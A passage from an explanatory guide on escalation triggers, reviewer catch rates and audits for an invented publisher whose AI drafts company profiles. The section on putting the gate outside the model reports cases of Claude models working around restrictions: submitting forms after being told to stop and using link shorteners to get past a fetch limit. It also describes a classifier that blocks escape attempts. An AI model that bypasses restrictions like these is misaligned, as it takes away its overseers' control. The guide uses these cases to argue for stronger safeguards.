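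- Exclude: ordinary business failure ("Tarn lost £3 million"); claims about a whole industry; a company's work against crime ("Tarn's software detects fraud").
- Borderline, and included: "was acquitted of fraud", because it repeats the charge; "filed its accounts two months late", because late filing is an offence in Britain.
- Borderline, and excluded: "the auditor resigned", unless the sentence gives or suggests a reason.
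- Owner and reason: the managing editor, because a false accusation can ruin somebody and lead to a libel claim.
- While an item waits: the profile goes out without the sentence.

The borderline cases are the most useful part. The publisher should take them from real drafts, because invented ones tend to be too clear-cut. The owner can decide each case using the four tests for claims, which include how much harm an error would do and whether a correction could undo it.

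### Do two editors agree?

Two editors now label the same statements without seeing each other's answers, because their agreement would prove very little if the second could see the first's labels.

Choosing those statements at random would waste most of the effort, because 100 random statements would contain about two accusations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with the same proportions, where missing one of two defects changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to take 40 items from each group, common or rare, and reweight the results to match the real mixture. The publisher has no labels to sort by yet, but it can search its drafts for legal terms and add statements from court reports. It can also add some random statements to catch what the search misses.

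The table shows one possible result for 100 statements, using the counts from another worked example in the guide.

| | Second editor: accusation | Second editor: not an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| First editor: accusation | 5 | 5 |
| First editor: not an accusation | 5 | 85 |

The editors agree on 90 statements out of 100. Each labels 90% of statements "not an accusation" and 10% "accusation", so they would agree on about 82 even if they labelled at random in those proportions. They would both choose "not an accusation" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both choose "accusation" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

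The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960 that allows for this. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.44 is "moderate", though they admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. The counts are more alarming, because both editors saw an accusation in only five of the 15 statements where at least one did.

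Kappa depends on the mixture of statements as well as on the editors. If the editors had agreed on 45 accusations and 45 harmless statements and disagreed on the other ten, observed agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. If both editors call everything harmless, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. With a sample of only 100, the true kappa here could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The publisher should therefore read the ten disagreements before worrying about the score.

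Of the editors' ten disagreements, perhaps four concern fines that a company paid without admitting fault, three concern denials, two concern civil lawsuits and one is a labeling mistake. The managing editor decides how to label the first nine and adds those decisions to the definition. The two editors then label a fresh sample, because they would remember the old one. If they now agree on 18 accusations and 178 harmless statements out of 200, and disagree on the remaining four, kappa rises to about 0.89.

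Some categories, perhaps "serious" and "minor" accusations, stay unclear after two or three rewrites. The publisher should merge such categories and apply the stricter rule, because a detector can't learn a distinction that the people labeling its training examples don't agree on.

### Run the AI beside the editors

At this stage the editors still write the profiles by hand, so the publisher can compare the AI's drafts with theirs, which it won't be able to do after launch. For two weeks the AI drafts the same profiles, but the editors don't see its drafts and the publisher publishes only the editors' text. The triggers also run, but only record which statements they would have sent for review. A third editor then settles the differences between the two versions without knowing which came from the AI.

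Suppose the two versions cover 5,000 statements and differ on 260. The third editor finds that only the AI was wrong in 105 cases, only the editors in 80, both in 15 and neither in 60. The comparison therefore exposed 120 AI errors and 95 editor errors. If the triggers would have sent 90 of the 120 AI errors to a person, the other 30 are missed escalations.

Those 30 deserve more attention than any total. If 18 of them involve companies whose financial year doesn't end in December, the publisher needs a trigger for such companies, which it was unlikely to think of in a meeting. Husain and Shankar advise writing checks for errors that developers have seen, and that works well here because none of these errors has reached a reader.

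The comparison misses errors that both versions share, for example when an editor and the AI copied the same wrong figure from a news article. To estimate how common such errors are, the third editor can check a random 300 of the 4,740 matching statements against the original documents.

### What 300 clean results prove

If the editor finds no errors in those 300 statements, the 3/n rule of thumb limits the error rate among the matching statements to about 1%, with 95% confidence. If exactly 1% were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a higher error rate would make that result even less likely. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

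The same arithmetic supports a limit on the error rate for any random sample, but the result is easy to overstate. An error rate of 1% across the publisher's whole output would still mean 100 wrong statements a month. If the checker notices only half of the errors, a sample of 300 with no errors found supports a limit of 2% rather than 1%. If all 300 statements come from ten annual reports, they count as far fewer than 300 independent checks, because one misread report can produce 30 errors or none. The publisher must also fix the sample size beforehand, since anyone who keeps drawing samples will eventually get one with no errors.

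The limit applies to the sampled mix of statements as a whole. A random 300 of the publisher's 10,000 statements would contain about six accusations. Even if all six were correct, the error rate among accusations could be as high as 39%.

### How many accusations does the detector miss?

The trigger detector makes mistakes too. If it finds 95% of the 200 monthly accusations, the other ten go out unreviewed, even though the written rule covers them. At the invented error rate of 5%, an average of one false accusation would go out unreviewed every two months. The true figure may be higher, because a sentence unusual enough for the detector to miss may also be one the AI has misunderstood.

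Reading a random sample of unflagged statements is a poor way to find the ten accusations the detector missed. A sample of 300 from the roughly 9,800 would have only about one chance in four of containing any of them, so it would usually show no misses. It is better to have editors label a whole month's output while they are still reading all of it, which takes about 42 hours at 15 seconds a statement. If the detector then finds 190 of the 200 accusations, its true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%, or 6 to 18 misses a month.

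One month contains few accusations of the subtler kinds, so the publisher should also write some. Someone who hasn't seen the detector's instructions takes 50 real accusations and writes four versions of each, keeping the facts the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the wording. The figures below are invented.

| Wording | Example | Found in the test | Number in a normal month | Expected misses |
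|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The regulator fined Tarn for false invoices" | 50 of 50 | 130 | 0 |
| Quotation | "'They robbed the pension fund,' a former driver said" | 47 of 50 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Inside another claim | "Tarn, whose founder later went to prison for fraud, has 60 lorries" | 44 of 50 | 25 | 3.0 |
| Hint | "The finance director left a week before the auditors found the gap" | 33 of 50 | 15 | 5.1 |

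The detector found 174 of the 200 test sentences, or 87%. This understates its detection rate in use, because hints make up a quarter of the test but less than a tenth of real accusations. Weighted by the mix of accusations in a normal month, the rate is about 95%. The detector found all 50 plainly worded accusations, but a sample of that size only supports an upper limit of about 6% on the miss rate, so it could still miss up to eight plain accusations a month.

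The test also needs harmless sentences that resemble the risky ones, such as "Tarn sells software that detects fraud", to count false alarms. The publisher should withhold some test sentences from whoever adjusts the detector, so that the adjustments don't fit only the test. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic tried its new blocking measures on the incidents in its October report and they stopped every one. The company presumably knew about those incidents when it designed the measures, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a new website.

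The publisher can reduce misses by setting the detector to flag more statements. Suppose a looser setting finds 198 of the 200 accusations but also flags 250 harmless statements, each of which an editor can dismiss in a minute. At the invented wage of $36 an hour, the false alarms cost $150 a month and reading the eight extra accusations costs $96. At a 5% error rate and $6,000 for each false accusation, the expected loss from missing those eight is $2,400. The looser setting is clearly better for accusations, but it would not be for founding years, where an error costs $60.

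A broader category can also help. "Says anything about a named person beyond their job title" is far easier to detect than "accuses somebody", and it would catch the finance director case.

### Put the gate outside the drafting model

The easiest way to enforce a trigger is to put it in the AI's instructions, such as "Don't publish accusations without approval," but another of Anthropic's incidents shows how this can fail. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, and the model submitted it several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would appear. The instruction was clear, but following it required Claude to identify the last click correctly. In a different case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

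Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit in the tool that fetches web pages. These cases come from tests and internal use, and nobody knows how common this is among customers' agents. They are still a strong reason to enforce the rule in software that the drafting model can't change.

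AWS recommends putting a gateway between the agent and its tools and writing the approval rules as code that runs before the agent can act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar gate, in which a classifier identifies attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The publisher's version can be simple. The drafting AI may write only to a holding table, and only a separate program has the website's password. That program releases a statement if the detector has labelled it and no trigger applies, or if an editor has approved that exact wording. It ignores the drafting AI's assurance that a sentence is fine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 test runs in which one model submitted finished work every time, although only 44% of it was correct.

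A review gate covers only the outputs sent through it. If the AI also has an open browser, it can still submit a web form without review, so the publisher should block all submissions and let the AI read only approved sites. The list should name approved sites because a list of forbidden ones would have to include every police department's site.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that a reviewer's rejection may be recorded without stopping anything. Before launch, somebody should therefore try to get a statement past the gate:

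- Reject a test statement and look for it on the website the next day.
- Approve a sentence, change one word and see whether the old approval still releases it.
- Switch off the detector. Statements should pile up in the holding table.
- Tell the drafting AI to publish directly.

### Choose a default for everything else

Some outputs will fit no category. An AI that reads a filing about a factory fire may write "Two workers remain in hospital", which is neither an accusation nor a routine company fact. The system should refuse uncategorised actions by default, as Singapore's agent framework advises. For statements, the publisher can send uncategorised ones to an editor for the first few months and count them. Editors can manage a hundred a month and turn the common ones into new categories, but a thousand would mean that the list is missing a large category.

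The detector needs an explicit "none of these" label for this to work. Without one, it has to assign the hospital sentence to another category, most likely "routine fact" because that is the largest.

The list must also set a default for items that nobody reviews in time. AWS suggests a deadline after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe option. For a new accusation, the safe option is to leave it out. But if the AI drafts a correction to a false accusation already on the website, holding the correction leaves the falsehood in place. In that case, the publisher should hide the disputed sentence at once and let an editor approve the new wording later.

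### Can the editors keep up?

The two weeks beside the editors are a good opportunity to time reviews, because an average guessed beforehand can easily be wrong by half. The publisher's estimates come to 1,250 reviews and 177 hours a month, with 20 minutes for an accusation and eight for a relationship. A manager who expected 1,200 escalations and allowed four minutes for each would budget only 80 hours.

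Testing has also added review work. The looser detector's 250 false alarms take about four hours a month and 100 uncategorised statements take about eight, which brings the monthly total to 189 hours, or roughly nine and a half hours each working day. Two editors can each review carefully for six hours a day, or 12 hours between them, so the plan seems to leave time to spare.

Editors can fall behind when companies publish their annual reports at the same time. If three times the usual number of statements arrive on one day, the editors end that day with more than 16 hours of work left. With about two and a half spare hours a day, they need over six working days to catch up. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue so that managers notice a backlog early. The publisher should also decide beforehand which items go first, because a correction can't wait a week the way a routine query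 about an address can.

If the publisher can't afford two editors, it can have the AI write less. Dropping the 300 forecasts and comparisons that the AI makes on its own account would free 25 hours a month. The publisher shouldn't halve the time for each review or let old items through unread.

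## How often do reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

Two editors with 189 hours of work a month protect the publisher only if they notice the wrong statements. In recent experiments, people caught between 14% and 82% of errors. They were best at catching typos and worst at catching a single dangerous item among many routine ones.

### Trust and rarity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An editor follows wrong advice when they approve "Aldmoor Group owns Tarn Freight" even though the same screen shows a 48% stake. They overlook an unflagged problem when they check every sentence of a profile but don't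 notice that it leaves out a bankruptcy.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggestion beside them. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was deliberately wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Gaube and colleagues tested advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had, so part of the problem may be deference to any ready-made answer.

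In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. Accuracy tended to fall when the AI alone was more accurate than the person, so adding a reviewer to a very accurate AI won't necessarily improve the result.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, the share containing a target is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. One explanation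 is that people get bored and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work in which people counted more things as targets when real targets became scarce. The direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. An editor who seldom sees a false accusation might therefore start rejecting fair accusations.

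Better AI can weaken review because reviewers trust it more and see fewer errors. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls automation bias a predictable response to real reliability, because doubting a system that is right 99.7% of the time can feel irrational. Suppose ten of the 200 accusations the invented publisher's editors review each month are false, and the editors catch 80% of those. A new model then gets only one wrong each month, and the catch rate falls to 50%. Readers are better off, because the publisher releases one false accusation every two months instead of two a month. But the same $2,400 of reviewing now prevents half an error a month instead of eight, and a manager who still assumes an 80% catch rate will underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

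The choice of trigger also affects how rare errors are among the statements reviewers see. The publisher's 80% threshold for routine facts sent editors 200 statements, of which 30% were wrong, while the 95% threshold sent 900, of which 12% were wrong. If the lower error rate reduced the catch rate from 90% to 80%, editors would catch 88 errors at the 95% threshold, compared with 54 at the 80% threshold. The 34 extra catches are worth $2,040, slightly less than the $2,100 that the extra reviews cost. Assuming a fixed catch rate can therefore make a threshold look worthwhile when it isn't.

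### What people caught in experiments

The experiment closest to the publisher's work is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

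Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. They also rejected correct figures, including one for BlackBerry that was right for a technical reason only 21% of them recognised.

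People spent nearly the same time on right and wrong answers, about 55 seconds. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of people didn't help. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience strongly shaped later reliance. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

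The publisher's editors would probably catch more rule errors than these results suggest, because they know what "ownership" means better than an online worker knows emissions accounting. But they would probably catch fewer typos. More than half of the scored figures in the experiment were wrong, and an editor who sees one swapped digit in 100 statements may be much less alert.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested hiding the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong and leaving the decision to a person, a remedy that resembles a confidence threshold. They gave 259 American hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one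 group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. To imitate an imperfect filter, the researchers also hid some correct predictions, which made up about one in nine of those hidden.

| Treatment decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
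| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by two points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

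If a publisher's escalation trigger marks two statements in a profile "please check" and leaves a third unmarked, the editor may assume the third is approved. It is safer to require the editor to answer a separate question about each item they are responsible for, such as "Is there a bankruptcy in the register? Yes or no."

Over-reliance can be even stronger when people choose to ask the AI themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones,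 according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong (Wharton Executive Education, *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*, 2026), so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review worked.

Experiments that use puzzles with no consequences may overstate how often reviewers miss errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. That is a fair reason not to apply a 20% catch rate to professional editors, but wrong advice can mislead experts too. Jabbour's clinicians regularly treat such patients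 and still scored 12 points lower when the advice was wrong.

### What a high approval rate means

At work, usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong, so managers look at approval rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

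Careless clicking could explain the 97%, but so could a set of commands that were nearly all safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. An approval rate can also be high because an earlier filter has removed the bad items, or because the user has already approved the plan that the commands carry out. Plans give people more to object to, including matters of taste, so the contrast with the 39% doesn't show which explanation is right.

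Planting a known error shows whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a study. The testers knew it was about coding but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, which the company was about to make the default in place of these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

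Real developers may well catch more than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of its product. But the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if developers caught many more. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. When software can recognise the danger in a line of code, human approval adds almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

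The time reviewers spend on each case can reveal more than their approvals do. Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. According to ProPublica, an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis and flagged the mismatches, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who put the time at ten seconds for 50 claims. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

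Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that patients had already received the care in question. The former executive who developed the system said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient.

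The doctors' signatures could protect patients only when the list was wrong, and it sometimes was. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test wasn't "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor overturned it seven months after the test. One case doesn't give an error rate, and Cigna would have had trouble calculating one from appeals, since it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

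### Can review make a bad system look safe?

The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because an agency can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the vendor and the agency can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using it at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that justification to public review.

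Cigna's system fits the argument closely, except that it is private. Many states required a doctor to review medical denials, and the denial letter had a doctor's name on it.

Defenders of human review can reply that it serves purposes besides catching errors. Pan points out in a letter to The Business Times that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Someone has to answer for a decision, the person it affects needs someone to appeal to, and developers can learn from reviewers' corrections where the AI fails.

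These benefits are real but don't all come from the same kind of review. Van Terheyden got his money because an outside doctor opened his medical record after a complaint, and he would have had the same right of appeal if no Cigna doctor had signed anything. The person who signs can be held accountable only if they could have known better, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case could not have.

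A correction log includes only the errors that reviewers catch, so it can misrepresent how often the AI makes each kind of error. Suppose the publisher's AI makes 100 typos and 100 mistakes about what counts as ownership, and its editors catch them at the rates in Beck's experiment. The log would show 82 typos and 31 ownership mistakes, and the developers would fix the typos first, even though more of the ownership mistakes went uncaught.

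Green's criticism is convincing against any review whose catch rate nobody has measured, including legally required reviews. It is much weaker against an organisation that measures the rate, publishes it and stops using the AI for a task when reviewers can't catch enough of its errors.

### Which remedies work?

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The publisher could show an editor Aldmoor's annual report and ask what share of Tarn Aldmoor holds, and whether that amounts to ownership, before revealing the AI's sentence. The editor should have to record an answer, because wrong predictions still misled Jabbour's clinicians, who read each patient's case before seeing the AI's predictions but gave their diagnosis only afterwards.

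This method takes longer because the editor does the work afresh instead of checking the AI's output. If it adds four minutes to each of the 200 disputed ownership statements, the publisher needs about 13 more hours of editing a month. People may also dislike it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The publisher should therefore save this method for accusations and disputed relationships.

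Showing reviewers evidence helps if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. An explanation that only sounds sensible can make them more likely to over-rely on the AI. So the editor should see the sentence in the annual report that gives the 48% figure, not a paragraph in which the AI argues that Aldmoor is the owner. The AI shouldn't choose the passage alone, because it may pick the news article that uses the word "owner". The publisher can set software to always show the latest official filing beside the AI's source.

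Some evidence supports limiting how many requests reviewers receive. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. Too many requests also lead people to turn the review off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again before running shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

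A limit on each reviewer's workload works best when the organisation removes harmless items from the queue instead of spreading them over more people, because removing them also raises the share of items that contain errors. A ban on approving items in batches is easy to introduce and would have stopped the practice that Cigna's former doctors described. A minimum time per item is less promising, because reviewers can wait without reading, and Wolfe and colleagues found that making people wait before they answered didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

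Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system reveals that the picture was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. The system is mainly used for training and monitoring, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

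The participants, all students, searched screens of similar shapes for a rare letter. In one experiment, with 32 people, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of two letters, and detection of the other didn't improve.

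A publisher that plants only blunt accusations, such as "was convicted of fraud", shouldn't expect its editors to get better at spotting hints, so it should plant every type of error it worries about. Becker's planted targets were also frequent, at least one in six of the items people saw. At that rate, the publisher would add 40 altered accusations to its monthly 200, for instance by changing "charged" to "convicted". The extra 40 would take editors 13 hours and cost $480.

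Fewer planted errors would still help measure the catch rate. If editors catch 30 of 40, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 86%. The release program must delete every planted sentence, whatever the editor decides, because otherwise the publisher will eventually publish one that libels somebody.

Planted errors also make it possible to tell reviewers immediately whether they were right, which is almost impossible with real statements because nobody yet knows which are wrong. PsyPost reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and an immediate "right" or "wrong" after each answer raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Even then, people accepted the faulty advice more than half the time. The feedback may account for most of the improvement, since a bonus alone had no effect in Beck's study, but the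 two studies used very different tasks.

None of this helps a reviewer who can't reject an output. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that reviewers need the authority to stop a decision, and that nobody will use that authority if they are penalized for it. This is a practitioner's opinion, but experience at Cigna gives it some support. Medical directors there received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

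Extra work can discourage reviewers from rejecting an output as effectively as a penalty can. Half of Beck's participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they accepted more errors than the other half. The effect was small, and overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A publisher can avoid this effect by letting editors reject a sentence without rewriting it and by asking for the same effort either way, such as a link to the supporting passage for an approval or to the contradicting passage for a rejection.

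### What does review cost?

According to Pan's letter, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running a bank's customer-service agent, while the AI model's usage fees make up 20 to 25%. Pan credits McKinsey but doesn't identify the report, the bank or how McKinsey counted reviewers' time, so the figures are a poor basis for anyone else's budget.

The share would be hard to interpret even with those details. At $36 an hour, the publisher's 189 hours of review cost about $6,800 a month. If its AI costs $2,000 a month, review makes up 77% of the total. If the AI's price halves and the review hours stay the same, the share rises to 87%.

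The cost per error caught is a more useful measure. If the publisher's editors caught only 13.6% of false accusations, the rate in Anthropic's test, each one caught would cost about $1,760 in reviews. Releasing a false accusation costs $6,000, so reviewing accusations saves money even at that catch rate. Reviewing every routine fact costs more than it saves, however careful the editors are.

Cigna also had to weigh the cost of review against the savings. Former executives told ProPublica that a proper denial, with a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, as much as many of the tests being claimed. For cheap claims, it had therefore been less expensive to pay the bill. Under the batch system, denials were still signed, but Cigna no longer paid for a review of each one. For one nerve test, Cigna expected the system to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and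 save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, which is less than a careful review of each would have cost. When an item isn't worth a real review, an organisation should release it, or pay it if it's a claim, and record that nobody checked it.

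## How are triggers audited and relaxed as automation expands?

Reviewers see only what the triggers send them, so an audit also has to sample items released without review. Suppose six months after launch, the invented publisher's editors review 1,200 statements a month and correct 100 of them. The system releases the other 8,800 without review, and the editors' corrections don't show whether 10 or 500 of those were wrong.

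### The elusion test

American lawyers have a standard check for this problem, called an elusion test. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks them by likely relevance, and people read from the top until relevant documents become scarce. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. If 2% of the sample is relevant, about 2% of all those documents probably are too.

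The publisher can draw 300 of its 8,800 released statements at random and have an editor compare each with the original documents. If all 300 are right, the rule of thumb from the pre-launch tests puts the error rate at no more than about 1%, which could still mean up to about 88 wrong statements a month.

A random sample is a poor way to find missed accusations, as it was in the pre-launch tests. Even if the detector missed 20 a month, a tenth of the total, half of such samples would contain none of them.

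Reviewers can also make errors, which an elusion test doesn't cover. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical case with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. A sample suggests that the unread pile contains 80,000 relevant documents, so the review seems to have found 76% of the total. But samples of the reviewed documents show that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, so the review actually found only 37%.

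Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. But he also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of a real case, in which an elusion test put the share of relevant documents found at 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of all the documents without knowing their earlier classifications, the figure was 64%. Federal judges in the Uber sexual assault and insulin pricing lawsuits have rejected plans that relied on an elusion test alone.

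The publisher should therefore also audit some of the statements that its editors approved or rejected. Planted errors also measure the editors' catch rate, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The auditor shouldn't know which group a statement came from. ACEDS warns of bias when checkers know that everything they are checking has already been judged irrelevant.

### Reading more of the risky groups

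A stratified sample divides the released statements into groups and takes a larger share from the riskier ones. The table shows how the publisher could divide the same 300 checks. Its results are invented.

| Released statements | Number | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a person together with a court, a regulator or a departure | 150 | 150 | 6 | 6 |
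| Other relationships | 1,050 | 75 | 3 | 42 |
| Everything else | 7,600 | 75 | 1 | 101 |

The auditor now reads every statement in the group most likely to contain a missed accusation, including "The finance director left a week before the auditors found the gap". Weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimated total of 149 errors, about half the 293 implied by the raw rate of ten in 300.

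The drawback is a less precise total, because the estimate of 101 depends on a single error and the true number in that group could be several hundred. A publisher that mainly wants to know its overall error rate should use a simple random sample, but one that worries about false accusations should stratify.

The groups shouldn't depend on the detector's own scores, because if the detector can't recognise hints, it will give them low scores and they will end up in "everything else". Grouping statements by a keyword search, or by a list of companies that recently appeared in court reports, leads to different mistakes. At three minutes a statement, the audit takes 15 hours a month and costs $540.

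### What to measure each month

The publisher should track five numbers separately for each category, since a total would consist mostly of routine facts.

| Measure | How the publisher counts it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | From the audit of released statements | Finding none may only mean that the sample was small |
| Unnecessary escalations | Correct statements that went to an editor although no rule required it | They can rise because the AI has improved |
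| Overrides | Statements that an editor changes or rejects | They fall if the AI improves, but also if editors stop looking closely |
| Complaints | Corrections that clients or the companies described ask for | Few companies complain about a flattering error |
| Queue time | Hours from escalation to decision, including the slowest tenth | It falls if editors rush |

An escalation rate can fall for good or bad reasons. At launch, the publisher's triggers sent editors 1,600 statements a month. Suppose that number later falls to 1,200, with 200 fewer false alarms, 80 fewer uncategorised statements, 70 fewer disputes about ownership and 50 fewer accusations. The false alarms fell because somebody improved the detector, and the disputes fell because the AI now writes "held 48%" instead of "owns".

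The 50 missing accusations are more worrying. Companies may have behaved better, or the detector may be missing a quarter of the accusations. The drafting AI may also have started to hint at wrongdoing that it used to state openly, for example because a developer rewrote its instructions to shorten the queue. The publisher can compare its count with an outside one, such as the number of court and regulator announcements about the companies it covers. If that number hasn't fallen, editors should search the released statements for missed accusations.

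GitLab points out that a rising escalation rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent is failing, because the agent may be handing over work it hasn't yet proved it can do. GitLab suggests also tracking whether the agent keeps stopping for the same reason. If 60 escalations a month concern the same type of filing, the publisher can write one drafting rule for it.

### When to test again

An audit describes the system that produced the sampled statements. Several events can make its results out of date:

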